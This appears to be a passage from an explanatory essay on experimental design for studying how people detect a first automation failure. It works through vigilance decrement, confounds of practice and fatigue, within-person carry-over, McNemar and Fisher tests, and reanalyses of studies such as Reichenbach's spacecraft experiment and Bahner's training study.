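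A miss rate can also show a difference that an average does not. Another commenter on van Zwet's post gave the example of two groups with the same mean, one with twice the standard deviation of the other. If the cut-off is half the smaller standard deviation from the mean, 31% of the less variable group and 40% of the more variable group fall beyond it. Similarly, if first failures made some people faster and others much slower, more people could miss the deadline without any change in the average, and those slow responses matter most for safety.

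Timing is even less helpful when the automation gives wrong advice. A participant who confirms a false diagnosis after five seconds has responded quickly and missed the failure. Treating that response as a censored detection assumes the participant was about as likely to reject the advice later as someone still examining it, which is implausible. The researcher has to count acceptance and rejection as different outcomes, each with its own time.

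### What measurements before the failure can add

An experimenter can stage only one first failure per person but can observe that person hundreds of times beforehand. Software can log every reading a participant opens, and an eye tracker can record how often they look at the automated display. These measures are precise enough to detect fairly small differences between groups, such as the extra checking that Reichenbach and colleagues found after an early error.

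Researchers have also tried to use such measures to predict who will catch a failure. *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), tested people's ability to spot aircraft conflicts by hand before they worked with automation. Those who were better at this intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed, although much of the variation remained unexplained.

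Skill is fairly stable, but attention and trust can change within a session. In a 2025 experiment, Griffiths and colleagues paused the simulation every three minutes and asked 204 students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in total, of which the automation missed six. The researchers compared the average of the last two ratings before each failure with the student's overall average.

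When students rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. A one-point difference in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40, and one in trust raised them by a factor of 1.36. None of these differences predicted response time across the two groups combined. About 63% of the variation in whether students resolved a conflict, and 85% of the variation in how fast, was within the same student, so even a perfect measure of stable ability would leave most of it unexplained.

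But the predictions have not been consistent. The same team's earlier experiment, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), found that rising trust slowed people down, by 9.79 seconds per point among those with high average trust. Rising fatigue sped up people with low average fatigue by 5.24 seconds per point, and workload had no effect. Neither the trust nor the fatigue result reappeared in 2025, when 102 students used the same kind of automation. These students reported more fatigue and workload than the 2022 participants, which might explain some of the discrepancy. It is still too early to predict a real controller's response from these ratings.

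Both experiments also relied on several failures per person. With only one failure per person, a researcher can't check whether a person does worse when more tired than usual, and has to compare tired people with rested ones.

Adjusting for even an imperfect predictor of response time can make the main comparison more precise. If a skill test taken beforehand has a correlation of 0.5 with response time, adjusting for it removes 25% of the variance, and the study needs about 25% fewer people. With a correlation of 0.3, the reduction is only 9%. Researchers should measure the predictor before the groups receive different treatment. For example, if a long reliable run makes people trust the automation more and therefore check it less, adjusting for trust at the end of the run would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

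These measures can't replace the failure itself, partly because they are ambiguous. Manzey and colleagues found that people did better on a secondary task when they had automated support. That could mean the automation had freed up attention they could spare, or that they were no longer watching the automation closely enough. So a participant with high side-task scores might catch the failure immediately or miss it.

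## Can the length of the reliable run be separated from practice, fatigue and time on task?

The main problem with comparing early and late first failures is that other things change along with the length of the reliable run. Someone who meets a first failure after two hours has seen more correct outputs than someone who meets it after ten minutes, but has also had more practice, become more tired, watched the display for longer and come closer to the end of the session. Any of these could change the miss rate, whatever the person thinks of the automation, and a more precise measure of detection can't separate their effects.

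### What else changes during a long run

A longer reliable run should increase misses if people check the automation less as it keeps working. Practice should reduce misses, because people who have spent longer with the displays know better what normal readings look like.

Time spent watching should also increase misses. Psychologists call the decline in detecting occasional signals during a long watch the vigilance decrement, and it can occur without automation. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s were the first major laboratory studies of it. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of research since then, presents results from three laboratories in which signals came about 30 times an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50%, within two hours or less.

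Tiredness is closely related, and it can come from opposite conditions. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, a review about drivers, lists both too little stimulation and sustained high workload among the causes of a vigilance decrement. People may therefore become less vigilant because the automation leaves them with nothing to do, or because they have too many other tasks.

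The approaching end of the session could make participants more alert or less. Suppose a participant guesses that exactly one failure will occur at a random moment in a 30-minute session. If nothing has happened after t minutes, the chance that it comes in the next minute is 1/(30 − t). That is 3% at the start, 10% with ten minutes left and 50% with two minutes left, so a participant who reasons this way should become more alert. Another participant may become less alert because they are thinking about what they will do after the session.

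If these influences simply added up, the early-versus-late comparison would measure:

m(long run) − m(short run) = reliance + lost vigilance + tiredness − practice ± nearness of the end

Suppose growing reliance adds 15 percentage points to the miss rate, lost vigilance and tiredness add 10, practice removes 20, and anticipation of the end removes 5. The measured difference is zero, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that reliance doesn't grow. In another task, lost vigilance alone might produce a difference of 10 points that looks like growing reliance.

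### A single failure in the first or last ten minutes

Molloy and Parasuraman's half-hour flight simulation, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), also included a group that only monitored the engines, a single complex task. This group did not catch the failure more often in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, unlike the people who steered and managed fuel as well as monitoring the engines, and those who did a simple vigilance task.

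The decline among people with several tasks could reflect growing reliance or ordinary loss of vigilance. However, people with a single complex task did not miss more late failures, which suggests that a run of correct outputs is not always enough to make people stop checking and that half an hour of watching does not always dull attention.

Reliance may lead to misses only when another task competes for attention. In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant kind were substantially worse at detecting failures, but only if they had other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

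That efficiency also suggests that the task may have been too easy to show a decline, with nearly everyone succeeding both early and late. Chance could also explain the apparent difference between the groups, because finding a clear decline in one group but not in the other does not establish that they differ. A researcher would have to compare the two declines directly.

To separate reliance from ordinary vigilance decline, an experimenter needs people who do all three tasks by hand and face a single engine malfunction, early or late. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two changes:

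[m(late) − m(early)] with automation − [m(late) − m(early)] by hand

If misses rise by 20 points over the session in both groups, the difference between the increases is zero, and automation has added nothing to the ordinary decline. Detection was better under manual control in the 1996 experiment, but that doesn't show that automation added to the decline, because people with automation could have been worse throughout the session without declining any faster.

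### An early or late failure on the motorway

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, December 2025) found no effect of the first failure's timing, although it measured trust instead of detection. Forty people supervised a simulated self-driving car for three drives of about 15 minutes each. They could watch YouTube while the car drove, but remained responsible for safety. In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. The first swerve came after 4.33 km (roughly 2 minutes) for half the drivers and after 21.61 km (roughly 10 minutes) for the other half.

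Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the failure and again ten seconds after it. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ranges from a drop 12 percentage points smaller after a late failure than after an early one to a drop 19 points larger. The study is therefore evidence against a very large effect of timing on trust, but not against a moderate one.

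The results provide little evidence about whether drivers would notice a late failure less often. A car that spends 20 seconds drifting into another lane is hard to miss, and trust can fall by the same amount in a driver who was watching the road and one who looked up from a video. Ebinger and colleagues also used eye-tracking glasses, but they analysed how monitoring changed around the failure only for the early-failure group.

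Everyone completed three drives in the same order. The first was in sunny weather with highly reliable automation. The second was in heavy rain, with half the payment supposedly at stake, and the car made four slight swerves towards the lane marking. The third contained the failure. Both groups had the same history, so the fixed order doesn't favour either one. But it weakens the contrast between them, because counted from the first drive, the early group had used the automation for about 32 minutes before the failure and the late group for about 40. Everyone may also have learned from the slight swerves that the system was imperfect, in which case the strong swerve was not their first failure.

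Ebinger and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have experienced the three drives as one long interaction, which would put the "early" failure in the middle. To prevent this, they told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation. This would help only if participants believed it and set aside what they had learned from the previous version.

They did not vary the order because their collaborators were studying other research questions. They argued that any resulting bias would have worked against their hypotheses, because trust usually grows with use but was lower in the second drive. That is a reasonable defence of their comparison between low and high risk, but it doesn't apply to the timing of the failure.

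Ebinger and colleagues asked people about their trust at the same delay after each failure, which also avoided timing problems in two earlier experiments. Those experiments had disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more. One used a questionnaire after the session, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds. The other added up changes in trust during the session, so an early failure could affect more of the ratings, while a late failure left too few ratings to capture the full loss and recovery.

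### What each remedy leaves unsolved

An experimenter can compare the group with automation to a manual group at the same minute of the session. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, did this with 40 students who watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Half had an alert that flagged conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. The alert missed one conflict about 15 minutes into the session and another in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The other students had to find every conflict without an alert, including those two. Each conflict stayed on the display for 90 seconds.

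| | Conflict near the start | Conflict near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, with the alert | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Missed, by hand | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average detection time, with the alert | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Average detection time, by hand | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Two hours at the radar display seem to explain most of the rise from no misses to five, because the manual group, students who worked without the alert, had almost the same rise. Without that group, the rise would look like growing complacency.

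The detection times near the end must exclude the people who missed the conflict, because counting five of them as taking 90 seconds would have produced a much wider spread than Thackray and Touchstone reported. If we include them at 90 seconds, the averages near the end become 42.0 seconds with the alert and 37.1 by hand. The alert group was about 14 seconds slower near the start but only 5 seconds slower near the end. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted the opposite. But the alert group had already met one failure before the later conflict, which may have made them more careful.

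Subtracting the manual group's decline also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people with automation would have declined at the same rate for ordinary reasons. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) documents a decline in hazard detection during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. A later paper from the same research group compared automated with manual driving and states its result in its title, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024). The difference between the two groups could therefore include extra boredom as well as reliance. An airline might want to count both as harms of automation, but a researcher testing whether people rely more on a system after seeing it work would want to count only reliance.

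The groups also get different amounts of practice. Thackray and Touchstone's manual group had 24 same-altitude pairs to find in two hours, while the group with the alert had to find only the two it missed. A variant of the design would have everyone work for two hours but give one group the automation only for the last 30 minutes. The failure would then come at the same minute for both groups, after reliable runs of different lengths. The group that got the automation late would still have had 90 more minutes of manual practice, and possibly more fatigue from it.

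Another remedy is to vary the number of correct outputs while keeping the duration constant. For example, one group might see 5 correct diagnoses in half an hour and another 20. Both groups have spent the same time on the task when the automation fails, but the second group has been busier and has had more practice responding. The rate of events can also affect vigilance. According to *The vigilance decrement*, early researchers suggested that people mainly become more reluctant to report a signal when events are slow. When events are fast, people also become less able to tell signals from other events, although recent work disputes how much this loss contributes. The two groups may therefore differ in attention even if they do not differ in reliance.

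The 1993 experiment on constant and variable reliability avoids part of this difficulty because it compared the two after the same number of minutes. Time on task alone can't explain why people did worse with constant reliability. But neither kind of automation was perfect, so people encountered several failures, and the result may not apply to a first failure after an error-free run.

If the experimenter instead varies the duration and keeps the number of outputs constant, people with the longer run also have longer gaps between outputs. They may become bored, or use the gaps to inspect the system. If people judge reliability by time instead of by counting outputs, they may naturally trust a machine more because it has worked for two hours. This design can't distinguish the effect of that trust from the effect of two hours of fatigue.

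Rest breaks can reduce fatigue without changing how many correct outputs a person has seen. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the vigilance decrement, while urging people to be attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decrement. An experimenter could give half of a long-run group a break shortly before the failure. If the rested people caught the failure as often as people after a short run, lost vigilance would be more likely than the number of correct outputs to explain why the others caught it less often.

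But a break might also prompt people to reassess the automation. The kind of break matters too. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people detected more automation failures after ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session. Those ten minutes could have restored their attention, refreshed their skill or reduced their reliance on the automation, so the improvement doesn't show why they had missed more failures earlier.

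Splitting the run over several sessions is a longer version of the same remedy. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested people's ability to detect a single automation failure over three sessions and found that monitoring got worse with experience, although practice should have improved it. If people rest properly between sessions, fatigue is also a less plausible explanation, and growing reliance a more plausible one. But people may also be less interested in the experiment by the third session.

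Training everyone to a fixed standard, as Reichenbach and colleagues did with their qualifying test, makes practice during the run less important. However, people can keep improving after they pass, and slow learners need more training. In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez had ten pilots simulate moon landings. Each pilot completed 32 test trials and between 34 and 46 practice trials, for a total of 66 to 78. Holding the training on an earlier day can keep slow learners from starting the run more tired, but they will still have spent longer with the simulator.

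Training people with the automation itself creates a different problem, because longer training increases both their skill and their exposure to the automation. Singh, at Banaras Hindu University, gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with automation of low, moderate or high reliability, then tested how well they detected malfunctions. Manual training avoids the added exposure, but it can't teach people to recognise automation failures without revealing some of them in advance.

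Finally, the experimenter can hide when the session will end, as Reichenbach and colleagues did by announcing more blocks than anyone would complete. Every group has to be told the same planned length. If the short-run group expects half an hour and the long-run group expects two hours, both may wait for a last-minute failure, or they may pace themselves differently from the start. Hiding the end makes a last-minute failure harder to anticipate, but participants still know roughly how long they signed up for, and it does not reduce the effects of fatigue or practice.

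### Four groups to separate outputs from minutes

An experimenter can combine two numbers of outputs with two durations. In the design below, every participant passes the same manual test on an earlier day, is told that the session may last two and a half hours, and then encounters the same single failure. The miss rates are invented to show what each explanation would predict if it were the only one that mattered.

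| Group | Correct outputs | Minutes | Outputs per hour | Misses if only outputs matter | Misses if only minutes matter | Misses if only the rate matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 5 | 120 | 2.5 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| D | 20 | 120 | 10 | 30% | 30% | 20% |

A study with only groups A and D, such as the comparison of 5 with 20 correct diagnoses in the spacecraft experiment, can't separate outputs from minutes because both increase together. With all four groups, the researcher can calculate an average effect for each:

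effect of outputs = [(B − A) + (D − C)] / 2

effect of minutes = [(C − A) + (D − B)] / 2

Here each letter stands for that group's miss rate. If only outputs matter, their effect is 10 points and the effect of minutes is zero. If only minutes matter, the two values are swapped.

The last column of the table is harder to interpret. If people miss more failures only because outputs come faster, the formulas give an effect of +10 points for outputs and −10 for minutes. They would give the same numbers if reliance grew with each output while practice improved detection with each minute. No choice of group sizes can separate these two explanations, because the rate is the number of outputs divided by the number of minutes, so changing one of the three always changes at least one of the others.

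One partial solution is to keep all four groups about equally busy by giving each 40 jobs an hour, with unrelated manual tasks filling the gaps between the automation's outputs. Group B would need no extra tasks, A would need 15, D 60 and C 75. But manual tasks draw attention away from the automation, so it's best to keep them short and make sure they don't overlap with the failure.

The four-group design needs no more people than a two-group comparison, because every participant contributes to both estimates. Detecting an increase in misses from 20% to 30% again takes about 294 people on each side of a comparison. Groups A and C together form one side of the outputs comparison, and B and D form the other, so each group needs about 147 people, or 588 in total. At the €70 per person paid in the spacecraft experiment, payments would total about €41,000. To test whether outputs matter more after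 two hours than after half an hour, the researcher would compare D − C with B − A. Detecting a 10-point difference between those two effects would take about four times as many people.

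## Why is a participant's second failure not a fair comparison for the first?

Since separate groups have to be so large, an experimenter might prefer to make the automation fail twice and compare each participant's two responses. Psychologists often use these within-person comparisons because each person serves as their own control. A participant with poor eyesight has it at both failures, so eyesight can't explain a difference in miss rate between the first failure and the second. The design also needs only about half as many people in total as two separate groups.

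Besides making people no longer surprised by a failure, the first failure may teach them how to handle one. People who never notice the first failure may not change at all.

### Counting the people who changed

Some participants will miss both failures and others will catch both. Their answers don't show which failure was easier to miss, so McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the people whose answers changed. Let b be the number who missed the first failure and caught the second, and c the number who caught the first and missed the second. If the two failures are equally easy to miss, anyone who changed was equally likely to change in either direction, as with a coin toss. The researcher calculates:

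χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

As in the ordinary chi-square test, a value above 3.84 is significant.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) illustrates the test with 21 children examined for over-sensitive airways before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed the condition, one lost it and 13 stayed the same. The formula gives (7 − 1)²/8 = 4.5, for a p-value of 0.034. An exact version of the test treats the eight changes as coin tosses instead of using a smooth curve. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 is then 18/256, or 0.070.

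Researchers often use the exact version for small samples, but Fagerland and colleagues advised against it because it is too cautious. In their calculations for 10 to 30 pairs, it produced false positives less than 1% of the time on average, well below the 5% the threshold allows. They recommended a mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of 0.039 for the children.

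A researcher has to count changes in both directions. Suppose 100 people each have an even chance of missing each failure, and 50 of them miss the first. About 25 of those 50 will catch the second by luck, which looks like learning. But about 25 of the 50 who caught the first will miss the second, so the net improvement, b − c, is about zero.

### What changes between the two failures

In most within-person experiments, researchers counterbalance the order of the conditions. To compare two display designs, for example, they have half the participants use design A first and the other half use design B first. If practice helps equally with whichever design comes second, its effect cancels out.

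An experimenter can counterbalance the faults in a failure study by giving half the participants a blocked valve first and a leaking valve second, and the other half the reverse. Then neither the first nor the second failure involves an easier fault on average. But the experimenter can't counterbalance the first and second failures themselves, because every participant has the first before the second.

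Drug trials have a similar problem, called carry-over, when one treatment still has an effect when the next begins. Researchers can often wait until the first drug has left the body, but people don't forget a failure as predictably, and it is hard to tell when they have. In the spacecraft experiment, participants' trust in the aid recovered after an early error, but they kept up their extra checking, so a researcher who waited for trust to return would have started the second test too soon.

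An invented example shows how carry-over can mislead. An air traffic tool misses two conflicts. Each of 100 participants has an even chance of missing the first one, and 50 do. Of those 50, 20 find out they missed it when the two aircraft get too close, and the other 30 never learn that anything went wrong. The last two columns show how many participants miss the second conflict under two assumptions.

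| At the first failure | People | Miss the second, if only practice matters | Miss the second, if only surprise matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught it | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Missed it, found out later | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Missed it, never found out | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 22 |

In the practice column, people rely on the tool as much as before, but having seen what a missed conflict looks like, they are better at recognising one. This lowers their chance of missing it from 50% to 30%, and total misses fall from 50 to 36. Because 29 people improved and 15 got worse, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.035. The researcher would report a significant first-failure effect even though surprise played no part.

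In the last column, practice has no effect, but knowing that the tool has failed removes the surprise and lowers people's chance of missing a conflict from 50% to 10%, a true effect of 40 percentage points. The study finds a drop of only 28 points because 30 people are as unprepared for the second failure as they were for the first. A within-person comparison can therefore exaggerate or understate the effect of surprise, and the researcher can't tell which from the miss rates.

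Asking participants after the first failure whether they noticed anything would identify those 30 people, but it would also alert them. Leaving them out of the analysis is no better. All 30 missed the first failure, so removing them would artificially lower its miss rate from 50% to 29% (20 of 70).

### Giving the earlier failure to other people

Reichenbach and colleagues compared separate groups instead of comparing each person with themselves. They randomly assigned their 88 engineering students to four groups of 22. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session, and the other two did not. Within each pair, one group then saw 5 correct diagnoses and the other saw 20, before everyone received the critical wrong diagnosis at the end. The researchers compared only the responses to this last diagnosis. The table shows how many students made a commission error by following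 the wrong advice.

| | 5 correct diagnoses | 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |
| Total | 6 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 11 of 88 |

Time on task can't explain the difference between 9 and 2, because sessions of each length included a group that had an earlier failure and a group that didn't. In a within-person study, the second failure would always have come later in the session than the first.

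The students also rated their trust in the aid on a 10-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. Manzey and colleagues, who reported the same experiment again in 2012, wrote that the trust question was one of 18 in a questionnaire, so that participants would not guess its purpose. They analysed trust only in the two groups that worked for two hours. In the group with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped slightly below its starting level when the aid failed. In the group that had an early failure, trust fell at once, rose again slowly and never reached the other group's level. The final failure lowered it again, but by less than the early failure had.

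In the same two groups, the early failure led students to check more, raising the share of necessary readings they opened from 92.0% to 97.4%. The difference was significant, although the group that had the early failure took no longer to make its decisions.

The evidence that the early failure made students check more comes from one pair of groups, and the evidence that it reduced errors comes from another, so the experiment does not show that extra checking prevented errors. In the two groups whose checking was analysed, the error counts were 3 and 2. The large gap, 6 against 0, was between the two groups that worked for only half an hour, and neither paper analyses their checking or trust.

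This mismatch could be due to chance, since an exact test of whether the early failure helped more in the short session than in the long one gives a p-value of 0.16.

### How strong is nine against two?

Reichenbach and colleagues reported a chi-square value of 5.10 for the main comparison, with p below 0.03. We can check this by hand. The expected counts are 5.5 errors and 38.5 correct rejections on each side, and all four observed counts differ from these by 3.5:

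χ² = 3.5² × (1/5.5 + 1/5.5 + 1/38.5 + 1/38.5) = 5.09

This matches the published value apart from rounding. Some statisticians add a continuity correction because the test uses a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. The correction reduces each gap by half a person, from 3.5 to 3, which lowers the value to 3.74 and raises the p-value from 0.024 to 0.053.

The table below adds Fisher's exact test and its mid-p version, which Fagerland and colleagues described as a good compromise between caution and power for two separate groups. The last column shows the result if one of the nine errors had occurred in the other group.

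| Test | p-value for 9 against 2 | p-value for 8 against 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.024 | 0.11 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.053 | 0.20 |
| Fisher's exact | 0.049 | 0.20 |
| Fisher's mid-p | 0.028 | 0.12 |

One of the four tests puts the actual result just outside the conventional threshold, but p-values of 0.049 and 0.053 are practically equivalent as evidence. All four tests give some evidence of an effect, though none of it is strong. A 95% interval for the difference, based on the two Wilson intervals, runs from about 2 to 30 percentage points, so the early failure could have kept anywhere from almost no students to nearly a third of them from making an error.

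A change of one error affects the p-value much more than a change of test does. With 8 errors against 3, no version of the test comes close to significance. One of the 11 students followed the wrong advice despite knowing that the readings contradicted it. If he was in a group with no earlier failure and had clicked the other button, the count would have been 8 against 2, and Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 0.09.

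The result is fragile, but it could still be right. The researchers expected an early failure to make people more careful, and the difference went in that direction. However, a repeat of the experiment could easily find 7 errors against 4 and appear to contradict the result, even if the early failure has the same effect on everyone.

### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

Reichenbach and colleagues also tested whether a longer reliable run leads to more errors and found no significant effect. Their test used all 88 students, comparing 6 errors after a run of 5 correct diagnoses with 5 errors after a run of 20. But half of those students had already met a failure, which should stop reliance from building up. The relevant comparison is among the 44 students with no earlier failure, where 6 of 22 (27%) followed the wrong advice after the short run and 3 of 22 (14%) after the long one (Fisher's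 test, p = 0.46).

The long run could have made students more complacent without producing a significant result. With 6 errors in the short-run group, a chi-square test would have detected an increase only if at least 13 of the 22 students in the long-run group had followed the wrong advice, a rise in the error rate from 27% to 59%.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, Manzey and colleagues, shows how much such rates can vary. Fourteen students used the same kind of aid in the same simulated spacecraft. The aid made 18 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one, which 5 students (36%) followed. The long-run group in the later experiment had almost the same experience, with 20 correct diagnoses over two hours, and 14% of them followed the wrong one that came next. This difference is larger than the one between the short and long runs, and it too could be chance (p = 0.22).

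Students who worked for two hours also had breaks of about three minutes between blocks, while those who worked for half an hour had none. Short breaks can restore vigilance, so the breaks may have hidden some of the harm of a long run.

### What else did the early failure teach?

If the drop from nine errors to two was not chance, the early failure probably caused it, because participants were randomly assigned. Random assignment can't show which part of the experience mattered.

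All the students had heard that the aid was not perfect, but only the half who saw the early failure had seen that a wrong message looked like any other. A student could learn from this to compare the message with the readings more carefully and still be just as surprised by another mistake.

The first failure also gave students practice at diagnosing faults by hand. When the automation's diagnosis was correct, they only had to confirm it, but when it was wrong, they had to find the real fault themselves. Students who had not seen an earlier failure had last diagnosed a fault by hand on a previous day.

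Finally, the aid had a worse record by the second failure. Before the critical failure, students who had met an early failure had seen the aid get 5 of 6 diagnoses right (83%) in the short session and 20 of 21 (95%) in the long one. Everyone else had seen a perfect record. If people adjust their checking to how often the aid has been right, an early failure should help more in the short session, as the error counts suggest. This gradual adjustment would produce results here similar to those of a special effect of the first failure.

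For 44 students, the early wrong diagnosis was itself a first failure, but Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how many followed it. That count would have shown how people respond to a first failure when no reliable run came before it in the session, apart from a short practice trial. It would also have shown whether the later improvement came from students who had been fooled or from those who had caught the mistake.

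The experiment had no group working without the aid, so we don't know how many students would have misdiagnosed the critical fault by themselves. In the other experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 1 of 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the fault that the aid got wrong. If the two faults were about equally hard, the 2 errors in 44 after an early failure are roughly what we would expect from students without an aid.

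### Meeting failures in training

Bahner and colleagues moved the earlier failures into the training session. For about half of their students, the aid gave no alarm for two of ten faults during training, while the rest were only told that the aid could fail. To make sure the first group knew about both failures, the experimenters had them write down every fault they noticed and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit. This removes the problem of people who miss a failure and never find out.

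During the 100-minute main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more and missed the thirteenth. The experiment therefore allows comparisons between groups and between each group's responses to the two misses.

| Training | Overlooked the tenth fault | Overlooked the thirteenth fault |
|---|---|---|
| Only told that failures could happen | 80% | 22.2% |
| Also experienced two missed alarms | 18.2% | 18.2% |

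Both groups had been told about failures, so that information can't explain the gap at the tenth fault. Experiencing a missed alarm apparently taught students something that a warning did not. The students who had experienced one also checked the system more often while everything seemed normal, opening about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before a fault, compared with 14 in the other group. However, writing down faults and getting feedback may have trained them to search for unannounced ones, so the benefit may not come from the failures alone.

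The students who had only been told about failures improved by 58 percentage points between the tenth fault and the thirteenth. This within-person comparison is unreliable on its own, because the thirteenth fault may have been easier to spot or another half hour of practice may have helped. The other group met the same two faults at the same times and didn't improve, which makes those explanations less likely. But this is only a partial check, because just 2 of that group's 11 students overlooked the tenth fault, leaving little room for improvement even if the thirteenth was easier.

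Bahner and colleagues published only percentages, not how many students changed in each direction, so readers can't apply McNemar's test to the 58-point improvement. The percentages fit 8 of 10 students missing the first failure and 2 of 9 missing the second. If those nine were among the original ten, the exact p-value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many students improved and how many got worse. Researchers who stage two failures should publish how many participants missed both, caught both, caught only the first, and caught only the second.

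On the fourteenth and last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of students followed it. The share was almost the same in both groups, although by then every student had seen the aid miss at least two faults. Students who had learned to look for faults without an alarm were still unprepared for a wrong diagnosis.

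## How can the effect of being first be separated from the kind of failure?

In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, far more students followed the final wrong diagnosis than had overlooked the missed alarm before it. The wrong diagnosis was probably a more difficult kind of failure, but if we considered only the order, we would conclude that people get worse with each failure they meet.

The same confusion can also create an apparent first-failure effect. If every participant's first failure is of the same kind, many may miss it because it is the first or because that kind is hard to see.

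### A first-failure effect that comes only from difficulty

Suppose an air traffic tool can fail by missing two distant aircraft that are slowly converging, or by missing two that are already close together. Suppose also that whether a failure is the first has no effect on how controllers respond.

| Conflict the tool misses | Miss rate as a first failure | Miss rate as a later failure |
|---|---|---|
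| Slowly converging pair | 45% | 45% |
| Close pair | 20% | 20% |

If people miss a slow conflict 45% of the time and a close one 20% of the time, regardless of order, an experimenter who always stages the slow conflict first will report a first-failure effect of 25 percentage points. One who always stages the close conflict first will report that people get 25 points worse after experiencing a failure. Adding participants makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct the error.

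The mix does not have to be so extreme. If 80% of the first failures in a collection of studies are slow conflicts, but only 40% of the later ones are, the average miss rate is 40% for first failures and 30% for later ones, a 10-point difference that comes entirely from the mix.

Real failures differ in this way too. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on failure detection, describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots flew simulated landings. The pilots took longer to detect failures in the lateral axis (left-right steering) than in the longitudinal axis (pitch), even when their workload was similar.

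How easily people catch a failure also depends on what other information they can see. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid gave them perfect advice for resolving conflicts until it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes from the side, and the first failure harmed their performance much less than it harmed the others'. Both groups received the same bad advice as their first failure, so order can't explain the difference. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because each group had only about 24 people.

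### Wrong advice and missing advice at the first failure

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested two kinds of first failure on separate groups of participants. Participants ran a simulated environmental control process and had to diagnose faults. Those with a decision aid completed several trials in which it worked perfectly. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

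While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Both failures made all three worse. People whose aid had disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

Everyone with an aid was experiencing a first failure, so the difference between the two groups can't come from one failure being first and the other later. Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice had not ruled this out, because participants had more reason to expect one error than the other. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, for example, the wrong diagnosis followed two missed alarms.

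But the experiment doesn't show how much harm came from a failure being the first. Wrong advice might mislead people just as often the fifth time, because checking a plausible diagnosis is hard work. Or it might mislead them mainly the first time, before they know that the aid makes mistakes. To tell which is true, Wickens and colleagues would have needed groups that met the same two failures after an earlier one. The control group never had an aid, so it can show how hard the fault is to diagnose alone, but not how people respond to an aid they have already seen fail.

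*Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press article in Aviation Today, reported a similar pattern. People monitoring flight instruments made errors 65% of the time when a computer prompted them to do something wrong, even though the instruments contradicted it. When the computer failed to prompt a necessary action, they made errors 41% of the time. People without the computer missed only 3% of those same events, so the events were easy to notice for people who had no computer to rely on. These rates are not limited to first failures, so they can't show an effect of order either.

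"Missing advice" also covers failures that may look quite different to the participant. If an aid usually displays a diagnosis and then doesn't, the empty space may be a clue that something has gone wrong. There is no such clue when an air traffic tool misses a conflict, because the display looks the same as when there is no conflict. The modest loss of accuracy when the diagnostic aid disappeared is therefore weak evidence of how many people would fail to notice that an alarm hadn't sounded when it should have.

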